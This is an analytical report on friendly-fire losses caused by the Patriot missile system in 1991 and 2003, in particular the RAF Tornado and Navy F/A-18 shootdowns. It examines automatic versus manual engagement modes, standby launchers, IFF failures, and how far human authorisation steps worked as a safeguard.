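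Hawley wrote in 2017 that for roughly twenty years systems like Patriot had operated under a legal mandate for "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. The mandate was in Title 10, the part of American federal law that governs the armed forces. In his experience it had little effect on how the Army built or used these weapons, because officials considered it met if there was a person at the console. By that standard, a crew operating in automatic mode would have satisfied it.

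Standby does not appear to have been routine either. Hawley describes the use of standby launchers in 2003 as a decision that followed the first aircraft loss that year, so the practice was presumably new to the crews. Some units may have had stricter rules, since the 1987 manual left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures. But there is no documentary evidence that the Army as a whole required manual mode or standby launchers between the end of the 1991 war and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

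Part of the explanation may be that the false launches featured so little in official accounts of the war. The 11th Air Defense Artillery Brigade wrote in an after-action report, declassified by the U.S. Army (1996), that the high- and medium-altitude missile units had "thoroughly blunted the enemy's only offensive action". GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1992 that the project office's assessment of Patriot's performance left out the number of false targets. The assessment also did not fully account for the missiles fired.

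The public dispute that followed was about how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed, rather than about the false launches. The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few, and concluded that the administration and the manufacturer, Raytheon, had misled Congress and the public. Because the Army was defending its record on hits, it had little incentive to discuss the false launches.

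### Sixty seconds

Complacency is only part of the explanation for the return to automatic mode. By the 1990s the U.S. Army also had a better argument for it than the intense conflicts the 1987 manual had expected. In 1997 the Army wrote that the threat in Europe was rapidly diminishing and that an enemy elsewhere might be unable to mount a massive Soviet-style air operation. It called ballistic missiles "perhaps the most alarming air threat" in other regions. The main difficulty was now the speed of each missile rather than the number of aircraft.

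Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part directly in its steps, and that it requires more automation than manual mode provides.

The Army keeps Patriot's actual capabilities in a classified manual, so this estimate assumes that the radar picks up a missile 60 seconds before impact. The 1997 manual puts the upper limit for short-range ballistic missiles at 200 kilometres. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees needs a speed equal to the square root of the product of its range and the acceleration of gravity, which is about 1.4 kilometres per second for a range of 200 kilometres. One minute before impact, that missile is about 42 kilometres up and 73 kilometres from its target. A missile with a range of 600 kilometres travels at about 2.4 kilometres per second,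 so a radar that first saw it at the same distance would give the crew only about half a minute.

The times for the crew's work are Bertuccelli's classroom estimates. The Patriot missile's flight time is also an assumption, based on an average speed of one kilometre per second and an interception 15 kilometres away.

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and warning | 20 | Bertuccelli's estimate |
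| Officer verifies the target and decides | 10 to 60 | Bertuccelli's estimate |
| Selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile | 20 | Bertuccelli's estimate |
| Flight to the target | 15 | Assumption |
| Total with the officer's decision | 65 to 115 | Sum |
| Total without it | 55 | Sum |

On these figures, the fastest officer is five seconds too late and the slowest is almost a minute too late. If the computer fires without waiting for an officer, the battery has five seconds to spare.

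The estimate of 40 seconds for detection, warning and preparing a launcher seems long, since computers do most of that work. If these steps took 15 seconds, an officer would have 30 seconds left. That might be enough time for a trained person to answer one clear question about one track, but hardly enough to call battalion headquarters, explain the situation and wait for a reply. If several missiles arrived together, the officer would have to divide those 30 seconds among them.

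The Defense Science Board's *Theater Missile Defense* (1996), by a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, pointed out that Iraq had fired only 88 missiles in 1991 and that a major regional opponent could afford thousands. Hawley considers an attack by many ballistic missiles one of the cases that clearly require a high level of automation, because operators who tried to approve each shot could not keep up.

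Early warning can restore some of the crew's time to decide. By Bertuccelli's figures, an Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Scud, was in flight for at least six minutes. A satellite warning could therefore reach the crew well before the missile came into radar range, and the officer could do much of his thinking in advance. The Al Samoud's flight took about half as long, so a warning that took two minutes to arrive would leave him little time to prepare.

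These arguments for automatic fire apply to ballistic missiles but not to aircraft, which are slower and which a crew can often watch for longer. One compromise is to let the computer fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require an order for everything else. The Army could set Patriot roughly this way by 2003, when, according to Hawley, batteries were in an automatic mode specifically for tactical ballistic missiles.

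The compromise works only if the computer classifies targets correctly. If it classifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, or creates a missile track out of stray signals, the track falls under automatic mode and the rule about aircraft offers no protection. The false targets of 1991 were of this kind, and they could have caused the same launches in a battery with the divided setting.

### Hawley's 1992 paper and the experience of the crews

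During his project at Fort Bliss, Hawley read the research on how people work with automated systems. He concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He told the developers of the system and its training, but "got nowhere". To focus these discussions, he wrote a paper, "The Human Side of Automation", which summarised the research and applied it to command and control in air defence. The paper was not published, and Hawley moved on to other work after the project ended in late 1992.

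His later article summarises the research in this field. People are bad at staying alert through long uneventful periods. After a machine has been right many times, they skip checks they would otherwise make. An operator who has only been watching is slower to notice a fault, and takes longer to regain control because he first has to work out what is happening. A Patriot crew in automatic mode has almost no time to spare for that delay.

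Hawley also thinks that more automation often requires more skill from the operator, although he says people commonly believe it requires less. A crew that fires by hand has to know its procedures, but supervising a computer requires knowing how it reaches its conclusions and when they are likely to be wrong.

After the 1991 war, he writes, the Army staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and cut both individual and crew training. He gives no figures for either change. In his view, the remaining training focused on getting crews certified for duty and relied too much on fixed drills, with too few hard cases that would have taught crews to question a track. Meanwhile, the Army encouraged crews to trust the system without question. He regards an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice, whatever the manual allows the crew to do.

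Switching from automatic to manual mode would have given the Army a pause before each launch, but an operator who has learned to accept the computer's label will probably use that pause only to approve the computer's recommendation.

Hawley is the main source for the claim that he foresaw the problem. He reports that one of the Army's investigators of the 2003 losses had a copy of the paper and told him it had predicted everything. That is generous, since a paper about general human weaknesses could not predict particular accidents. Still, he had identified the weak point more than ten years before the losses, and others also expected trouble. The Defense Science Board warned in 1996 that cruise missiles would bring problems of identification and fratricide "that were not present in Desert Storm", the 1991 campaign. Cruise missiles fly low and have engines like those of aircraft, so a defence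 against them must also search the airspace where friendly pilots fly. The panel also criticised insufficient testing and "too much hubris" about computer models.

### Friendly aircraft in the exercises of 2000 and 2002

Hawley writes that some of the same kinds of incidents as in the 1991 war occurred in later operational tests, though he does not say how many or when. A spokesperson for the US Joint Forces Command told Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" during a joint field evaluation in March 2000. An exercise in April 2002 included "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces", which put nobody in danger.

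In the two statements, the spokesperson did not say how many friendly aircraft Patriot handled correctly, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The spokesperson also did not say whether the batteries were in automatic or manual mode, or whether the computer got the classification wrong, the identification wrong or both. The exercises would count against manual mode as a safeguard if a crew ordered the simulated shots by hand, but they would support Hawley's warning if the computer chose them in automatic mode.

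Even without these details, the results showed the Army that Patriot could select friendly aircraft as targets in conditions far less confusing than a war. The Army had about eleven months between the second exercise and the invasion of Iraq to act on them. The spokesperson described the two exercises to Boese in late April 2003, after Patriot missiles had shot down two coalition aircraft.

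## March 2003: the British Tornado

The first of these aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A, serial number ZG710, flown by Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. It was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Main had just begun the descent and was at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres) when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both men instantly. The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The board had the wreckage, the accident data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, and it shared information with the US Army's investigators.

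Some accounts date the loss to 22 March and others to 23 March, and both are right. The RAF used Greenwich time, by which the missile struck at 23:48 on 22 March. It was then 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery. An IFF query got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence.

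### Who released the missile

The Ministry of Defence wrote that the Patriot crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide whether to engage, but it did not name the engagement mode. A British defence official told The Times (*Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed*, 2004) that the crew had followed a strict computerised procedure. That description could fit either mode.

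The plainest statement of the battery's mode is in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which Scharre wrote in 2016 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote that the battery was in a "semi-autonomous mode" that required human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the shot. This report calls that manual mode. Scharre dated the loss to 24 March, which is wrong in either time zone, so his details need some caution.

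Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that Patriot can be in different modes for different threats, and that the Army ordered manual mode for anti-radiation missiles after the Tornado was lost. If that order changed anything, some batteries must have been in automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles before it. The battery that shot down the Tornado may not have been one of them. In the book, the lieutenant in charge radios other units before the crew decides to fire, whereas in automatic mode the crew would only have had to decide whether to stop the computer from firing.

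The battery was probably in manual mode for this kind of threat, and a person gave the order to fire the missile at the track. Neither the British summary nor the American news release mentions the mode, so this conclusion depends mostly on Scharre. If he is right, two-step authorisation was in place but failed.

The board used the phrase "autonomous Patriot battery operation" to mean that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters. The phrase did not refer to whether a person or a computer fired the missile, but it has caused some confusion. Flight International (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean automatic fire.

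### A missile on the screen

The board named eight contributory factors. For most of them, how much another authorising step would have helped depends on who would have taken it. The step could have been another switch for the crew to operate, such as one bringing a launcher from standby to ready, or approval from somebody outside the control station.

One factor was how Patriot's computer recognises an anti-radiation missile, using criteria such as its flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

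A second look at the screen would not have exposed this fault, because the track met the criteria. An intelligence officer might have helped. According to The Times, Iraq's air force never joined the fighting, and Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war. Nobody could be sure of that on the third day of air strikes, but aircraft usually launch such missiles, so anyone who knew that no Iraqi aircraft was flying would have had reason to doubt the symbol.

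McCarthy (2013) argued in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that battalion headquarters could have given the crew narrower criteria by voice radio, which the crew could then have entered by hand. Headquarters would have had to do this before the Tornado appeared, because there was no time to reset the computer during the engagement.

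### Fast reactions and the value of a pause

The board also criticised Patriot's firing doctrine and training. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that this crew was fully trained, but that the training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. Scharre writes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot might misclassify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training.

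Another operator with the same training would have had no new information and would probably have approved the shot. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the tactical control officer as relying solely on the system's recommendation. Hawley, who later studied the losses for the US Army, thought the crew had done what it was trained to do.

Even so, an extra step might have saved the Tornado by delaying the launch, even without giving anyone new information. The board believed that if the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as its flight path changed, because an aircraft coming in to land has to level off or turn, while an anti-radiation missile keeps heading for the radar. The board did not estimate how long the delay would have needed to be. If the track had been a real missile, the same delay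 could have let it destroy the radar and perhaps kill the battery's crew.

It is unclear how much time the crew had. The Cove's article says three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, but gives no source. The Times reported that the aircraft was about 16 miles (26 km) from the battery when the missile hit. At an average speed of one kilometre per second, the Patriot missile would have covered that distance in less than half a minute, leaving roughly two and a half minutes between classification and launch. The board's "about one minute" may be the time left after the IFF queries and radio calls, or the three-minute figure may be wrong. The Times also described the 16 miles as one minute's flying time, but this implies a supersonic speed of 960 miles per hour, which is implausible for a Tornado coming in to land.

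The difference matters for any safeguard that depends on checking with someone else. Two and a half minutes might be enough for a call through another battery, but one minute probably is not.

### Rules that the crew obeyed

The board found that the crew had complied with the self-defence rules for anti-radiation missiles, but that these rules were not robust enough to prevent a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as such a missile. According to The Cove's article, the battery was under weapons tight, but this did not protect the Tornado because the misclassification made it a hostile target.

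A second person applying the same rules would also have had grounds to approve the launch, because the track was heading for the radar, met the criteria and had not answered the IFF query. To catch the mistake, that person would have needed a further test, such as confirmation from another radar or an air controller. Requiring the crew to wait for that confirmation would have changed the rules of engagement, because the crew could no longer have fired in self-defence on its own judgement.

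### No direct line to headquarters

People outside the battery were the most likely to have useful information, but the crew had no direct link to them because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had voice and data links. It therefore had a narrower view of the airspace than a connected battery would have. The board thought a wider view would have made the crew more likely to identify the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

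The lieutenant did look for a second opinion. Scharre writes that she asked other Patriot units over the radio whether they could see an anti-radiation missile, and none of them could. This was new information, and it pointed the right way, but it could not settle the matter because the other radars might not have been in a position to see the missile. (Scharre attributes the battery's isolation to outdated equipment. The board, which had access to the witnesses, attributed it to equipment that had not arrived.)

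A rule requiring approval from battalion headquarters would have been a stronger safeguard in principle, but McCarthy thought relay delays made it unlikely that the crew could have spoken to headquarters and established in time that the Tornado was no threat. The rule would also have had to cover what the crew should do if no answer came. A requirement to hold fire until headquarters answered would probably have let the Tornado land safely, but it would have left a battery with poor communications unable to defend itself against a real missile. The Tornado would have had no protection during that minute if the crew could fire without an answer.

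Headquarters might not have recognised the aircraft either. The battalion had other sources of identification, but the board found that planning and communication had broken down between the organisations that shared the airspace.

### Silence on IFF

Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two IFF modes that could have identified the Tornado, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working throughout the engagement, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought the lack of direct communications might have made the codes harder to get. McCarthy explains that the data link normally carries such information, and without it the crew would have had to obtain the codes elsewhere and type them in.

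The other failure was on the aircraft. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 IFF successfully before engine start. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault, and the navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that the cockpit might not have shown a warning.

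Scharre calls the safeguard "doubly broken" and writes that the battery could not have seen the Tornado's signal even if the transponder had been working, but this is true only of Mode 1. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have saved the aircraft, because the same power failure may have disabled both modes.

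According to The Cove's article, the crew queried the track again before firing. A second query could help if the first reply had been lost, but not if the aircraft's transponder had no power. A second person in the control station would have seen the same lack of reply. If that person had also been required to check the Patriot battery's own equipment, they might have discovered that it lacked the Mode 1 codes and given the missing reply less weight.

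A controller following the two Tornados might have recognised the track with no IFF reply as the second aircraft of the pair, because it was behind an aircraft whose IFF was working. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the first Tornado also appeared as a friend on the battery's screen. If it did, the crew missed or did not understand a clue; otherwise, the crew needed someone else to tell it about the pair.

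### What air traffic control knew

The remaining factors were the aircraft's route and the instructions to its crew. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. The board thought it might have taken a different route if the procedures had allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the reach of their missiles. Crews had a procedure for a failed IFF, but Main and Williams did not know that theirs had failed. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

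Another switch in the battery would not have corrected any of this. However, according to The Cove's article, air traffic control had cleared the Tornado to land. If so, a controller knew that a friendly aircraft was descending towards the base while the Patriot crew was treating it as a missile.

An authorising step that included this controller could have caught the mistake, whatever criteria the computer used and whether or not the transponder was working. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, might also have caught it. Either would have had to match the battery's track to the right aircraft and get a message to the battery's crew before they fired, but the battery had no data link and little time.

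### The British and American findings

Both governments announced their findings on 14 May 2004. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules of engagement. Its investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command said that a failure in the Tornado's transponder had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft.

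The British board agreed that the crew had followed its rules and that the aircraft's IFF had failed, but it looked further beyond the transponder for causes. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). He listed the failed IFF alongside the wide classification criteria and weak rules of engagement on the American side. The board also found faults in British equipment and in the coalition's airspace planning.

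The two findings are compatible if Central Command was mainly asking whether the soldiers had done anything wrong. But if the crew was neither negligent nor disobedient, that suggests manual mode is a weak safeguard, because another crew with the same training, rules and information would probably have given the same order.

The British recommendations mainly concerned the information available before a decision whether to fire. The board recommended closer coordination between the people who planned and ran air operations, and more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF challenge and response with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work in every kind of IFF failure. The US Army's immediate response included changing the firing controls by having batteries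 keep their launchers on standby.

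## April 2003: launchers on standby and the loss of a Navy F/A-18

The standby order left the batteries in automatic mode, so the computer could still choose targets, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a "second look" before a battery could fire. He does not name the commander who gave the order or the day it took effect.

Manual mode for every threat would have been a simpler remedy, but a person would then have had to order each shot at a ballistic missile, perhaps in less than a minute. American commanders took the missile threat seriously. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, reported in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that intelligence briefings before the invasion had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the route to Baghdad.

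Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, wanted a much stricter measure than standby. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he said the military should have taken Patriot out of action until it knew why the system was shooting down planes. That would have been safest for pilots, but it would have left troops on the ground without their main defence against the missiles Iraq was firing.

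Putting launchers on standby did not stop Patriot radars from frightening pilots. On 24 March, a day after a Patriot crew had mistaken a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, another Patriot crew's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles (48 km) south of Najaf. According to Dewitte (2003), in *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*, the jet was on its way to a mission near Baghdad. Its pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

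The Air Force insisted that the pilot had not known the radar was American, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Another F-16 pilot said that Patriots had regularly been locking on to American jets and now had one fewer radar with which to target them.

The lock alone does not prove that the battery was preparing to fire, although the Los Angeles Times described it that way. A battery still tracks aircraft with its radar when every launcher is on standby, and the pilot cannot tell how the crew has set the launchers. It is also unclear whether the standby order had reached this battery by 24 March.

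### False missiles before the invasion

Riggs and his team of reporters joined the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery in Kuwait in February 2003. Soon after, they watched soldiers in its operations centre follow the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

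More often, the screens showed missiles where there was nothing. Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such tracks before they came to Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about the problem and said they went to higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion, according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Douglas (2003), in *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an information paper from the Army's air defence school, complained that Patriot units in different parts of the theatre had not told each other about the anomalies they were seeing.

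The battalion therefore had more reason than most to double-check a missile symbol. By April its soldiers had also seen enough false tracks to have some idea of what one looked like. This experience helped little, because the track that led to the launch looked different from the earlier ones.

### The night of 2 April

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk with a second F/A-18 after a bombing mission over Iraq. Patriot batteries near Karbala, about 50 miles (80 km) from Baghdad, were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced north.

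A military news release from Qatar put the loss at about 11:30 pm on Wednesday 2 April, according to SpaceDaily. Aviation Safety Network's user-written entry, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives 00:45 on 3 April. Iraqi summer time was an hour ahead of Qatar time, which would account for most of the difference.

US Central Command published a summary of its investigation on 10 December 2004. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reported that one Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified battalion headquarters, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected the aircraft and made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting.

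Riggs identifies the second battery as Echo Battery, which he had accompanied earlier in the war. He had left by 2 April and relied on unnamed sources for what happened there. They told him that Echo's screen showed a highly credible ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's position. The symbol also showed that several batteries were tracking it. Headquarters confirmed the track.

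With seconds left before the predicted impact, an officer at headquarters ordered Echo to bring its launchers to "operate", the console's label for ready. Hawley quotes the order as "Bring your launchers to ready" and attributes it to the tactical director at headquarters. The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer already held a track that met its criteria, so it fired two missiles once launchers were available.

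White radioed that he could see two launches, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* attributes these details to White's father, who heard them from Navy officials. The other F/A-18 returned safely to the carrier.

The screens in Echo's control station showed that the missiles had destroyed the target, and Riggs describes the crew as euphoric. Hawley never believed the crew knew for certain that it had hit an F/A-18. Searchers found White's body in a lake ten days later.

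### When "ready" means "fire"

A Patriot battery can launch only when the computer has a track that meets its criteria, a launcher is at ready, and either the battery is in automatic mode or an operator has ordered fire. The table covers cases where the first condition is met and nobody intervenes to stop the engagement.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What the computer does with the track | Human acts still needed for a launch |
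|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Standby | Recommends an engagement but cannot launch | Two: bring a launcher to ready and order fire |
| Manual | Ready | Recommends an engagement and waits | One: order fire |
| Automatic | Standby | Selects the target but cannot launch | One: bring a launcher to ready |
| Automatic | Ready | Launches at the time it has calculated | None |

Echo Battery was in the third row, and the order to bring launchers to ready moved it to the fourth. Once the computer held a qualifying track, switching the launchers from standby to ready had the same effect as ordering them to fire, even though the controls for preparing a launcher and shooting at a target look separate on the console.

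According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted the launchers ready in case he then decided that the battery should fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure.

An order to bring launchers to ready can be harmless in automatic mode. If the computer holds no qualifying track, the order only prepares the battery for the next one. An officer could give it many times in training, or on a quiet night, and see nothing happen. But under the standby rule he would have little reason to give it in war until a threatening track appeared, and the battery could then fire automatically once the launchers were ready.

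The second look therefore had to come before the order, while the launchers were still on standby, but the director seems to have expected it to come afterwards. Patriot's override time of up to 30 seconds might have given him a short pause after the order. But if the countdown ran while the launchers were on standby, it could have ended before he gave the order.

In manual mode, the same order would have brought the launchers to ready, and the computer would have recommended an engagement. No missile would have launched until somebody ordered fire at that track, which would have given the director the pause he thought he had.

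It is less certain that manual mode would have saved White, because it would have corrected the misunderstanding about the order but not the track. The crew believed that a missile was about to hit its position, and it had confirmation from headquarters. The crew might well have pressed the engage switch within seconds, much as the crew that shot down the Tornado had done.

If the "engage hold" switch worked for ballistic missiles as the 1997 manual describes, an operator could also have left the system in automatic mode and set the switch on the doubtful track before bringing the launchers to ready. That would have required the people involved to remember the engagement mode, which they seem to have forgotten.

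This kind of ignorance was not peculiar to one officer. Douglas listed among the Army's problems a "minimal" general knowledge of Patriot's initialization data, the values that crews enter before a battle, and of their effect on how the battle is fought. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, added that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the batteries' control stations and at battalion headquarters. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

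The battery's crew, which had to carry out the order, was the last group that could have caught the misunderstanding, and it was better placed than headquarters to know how its console was set. But if the crew thought headquarters wanted a launch, an order that caused one would not have seemed wrong. On USS Saratoga in 1992, a missile crew had also acted on a preparatory order without knowing what the officers behind it intended. That crew still had to press a fire button, whereas on 2 April the computer fired automatically.

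### Why the confirmation was worth so little

The reports from two batteries and headquarters made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile, according to Central Command's summary, as quoted by The Washington Post. The reports were not fully independent, so their agreement justified less confidence. Headquarters had no radar, so its confirmation rested on what the batteries sent in. The two batteries had separate radars but used the same kind of equipment, with software prone to the same errors.

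Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). If a radar hypothetically mistook one sortie in a thousand for a ballistic missile, it would show about 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about four out of five missile symbols would be false.

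If a second radar makes these mistakes at the same rate but for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong about the same sortie is one in a million. Requiring both radars to agree would then cut the expected number of false missiles from 41 to 0.04, or about one in 24 wars of this size. If both radars are wrong for the same reason, all 41 false missiles would remain, and the second radar would confirm each of them. The real error rates are not public, but Riggs wrote that the batteries saw hundreds of false missile tracks.

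A satellite warning would have been closer to independent evidence, because it does not come from a radar. Riggs's sources spoke of "further corroboration" that Iraq had launched a missile, but he does not say what the corroboration was. Warnings also may not have reached the batteries reliably. Douglas listed among the Army's problems a failure to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over two of its communications networks.

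IFF could not have settled the question either. Ballistic missiles never reply to IFF queries, so the lack of a reply would have been consistent with the crew's belief that the track was a missile. An Army briefing on friendly fire in Iraq and Afghanistan described electronic identification of friendly aircraft as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

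The operators' consoles may have offered a better check. According to Riggs, operators could press a tab to see more data on a track, which would show whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft. Echo's missiles launched before anyone had done so.

Alpha Battery, in the same battalion, was about 100 miles (160 km) south of Echo that night. Its screen showed the second F/A-18 first as an unknown target and then suddenly as a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha's officers had orders to launch but took the time to examine the flight data. They did not fire, and the aircraft got home.

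This is the best evidence from 2003 that a second look could work, although it comes from unnamed soldiers who had an interest in showing that somebody had been careful. Alpha was further from the front and had more time. Riggs does not give Alpha's engagement mode. If it was automatic, the launchers must have stayed on standby while the officers looked, because otherwise the computer could have fired without the officers' approval.

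Echo faced a similar choice the following day, when its radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but its officers did not trust the system and took no action. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If these tracks met the computer's criteria, the officers' distrust alone would not have prevented an automatic launch. The battery must also have had its launchers on standby or switched to manual mode.

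### Automatic launch or human approval

Hawley and Riggs agree that the missiles launched automatically after the order to bring the launchers to ready. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a different account, taken from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), an American military research organisation. In that account, the Patriot system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

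That describes manual mode. If it is right, a person explicitly ordered the shot at the F/A-18 on the computer's advice, as probably happened with the Tornado, and the remedy is an operator who questions recommendations. If Hawley is right, nobody gave such an order. The failure then lay in how standby and automatic mode worked together, and the remedy is a control that cannot be mistaken for something else.

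Central Command's wording supports parts of both accounts. According to its summary, as quoted by NBC News, headquarters "ordered the targeted battery to launch status and two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched". Hawley and Riggs likewise describe an order that changed the battery's status, followed directly by the launch. But according to the same summary, the headquarters staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to fire. The Washington Post went further and reported that headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

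Hawley's account is the most likely. He and his colleagues spent much of 2004 studying the two losses for the Army, and he says they read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people at Fort Bliss. His account also explains details that the CNA's does not, such as why the decisive order concerned the launchers. The CNA's may be a shortened description of the same event, since bringing the launchers to ready in automatic mode in effect approves the computer's choice.

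The tactical director's intention is harder to establish. Hawley does not give his source, and an officer under investigation would have good reason to say that he had not meant to fire. The director may also have believed that a launch was necessary but expected to give one more order before it, which would fit both Hawley's account and the official summary.

Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, though its summary did not identify the procedures or who broke them. The violation could have been a missing check on the track, a missing approval or the wrong wording. If it was a missing check, the procedures required a second look at the track and somebody skipped it. Electronic records might have helped to establish what happened, but according to Riggs none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The investigators of White's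 death therefore had no tapes from the battalion like those from USS Vincennes in 1988.

### Where the missile track came from

Central Command found that the batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile, and in 2007 Hawley also wrote of a misclassified aircraft. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that the battery had fired PAC-3 missiles at a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. PAC-3 missiles use their own seekers for the final approach and hit the target directly. In Hawley's later account, the seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

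The distinction affects which safeguards could have helped. If the computer had put the wrong label on White's aircraft, checking its speed or getting a reply from its transponder might have exposed the mistake. If the track was a phantom, White could have been in danger even if he had done everything right, because his aircraft might have appeared correctly as a friend while the missile symbol appeared elsewhere on the screen. Riggs's sources did say the radars were clearly showing friendly aircraft in the region at the time.

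Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, at first suspected the way the system interpreted IFF signals, according to the Los Angeles Times. He later proposed that overlapping Patriot radars could create false missile tracks. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own signal. If it picks up a neighbouring radar's signal that has bounced off an aircraft, and the computer treats this as an echo of its own, the aircraft will appear at the wrong distance. If the error keeps changing, the computer will also calculate the wrong speed, and the track may look like a missile's.

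This would explain why soldiers first saw the false tracks in Kuwait, where many batteries operated close together, and why Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them. It might also explain how an interceptor fired at a false track hit a real aircraft, because the false track would lie in roughly the same direction as the aircraft. It does not easily explain why two batteries appeared to confirm each other's tracks on 2 April, since radars in different places should get different false distances. The tracks may have matched by chance, or headquarters may have wrongly merged them. Postol's explanation remains a hypothesis that is difficult to test without recordings from the battalion.

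### The proposed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. According to Hawley, the reason was his failure to terminate the engagement, not his order to bring the launchers to ready. The board thought there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missiles had launched.

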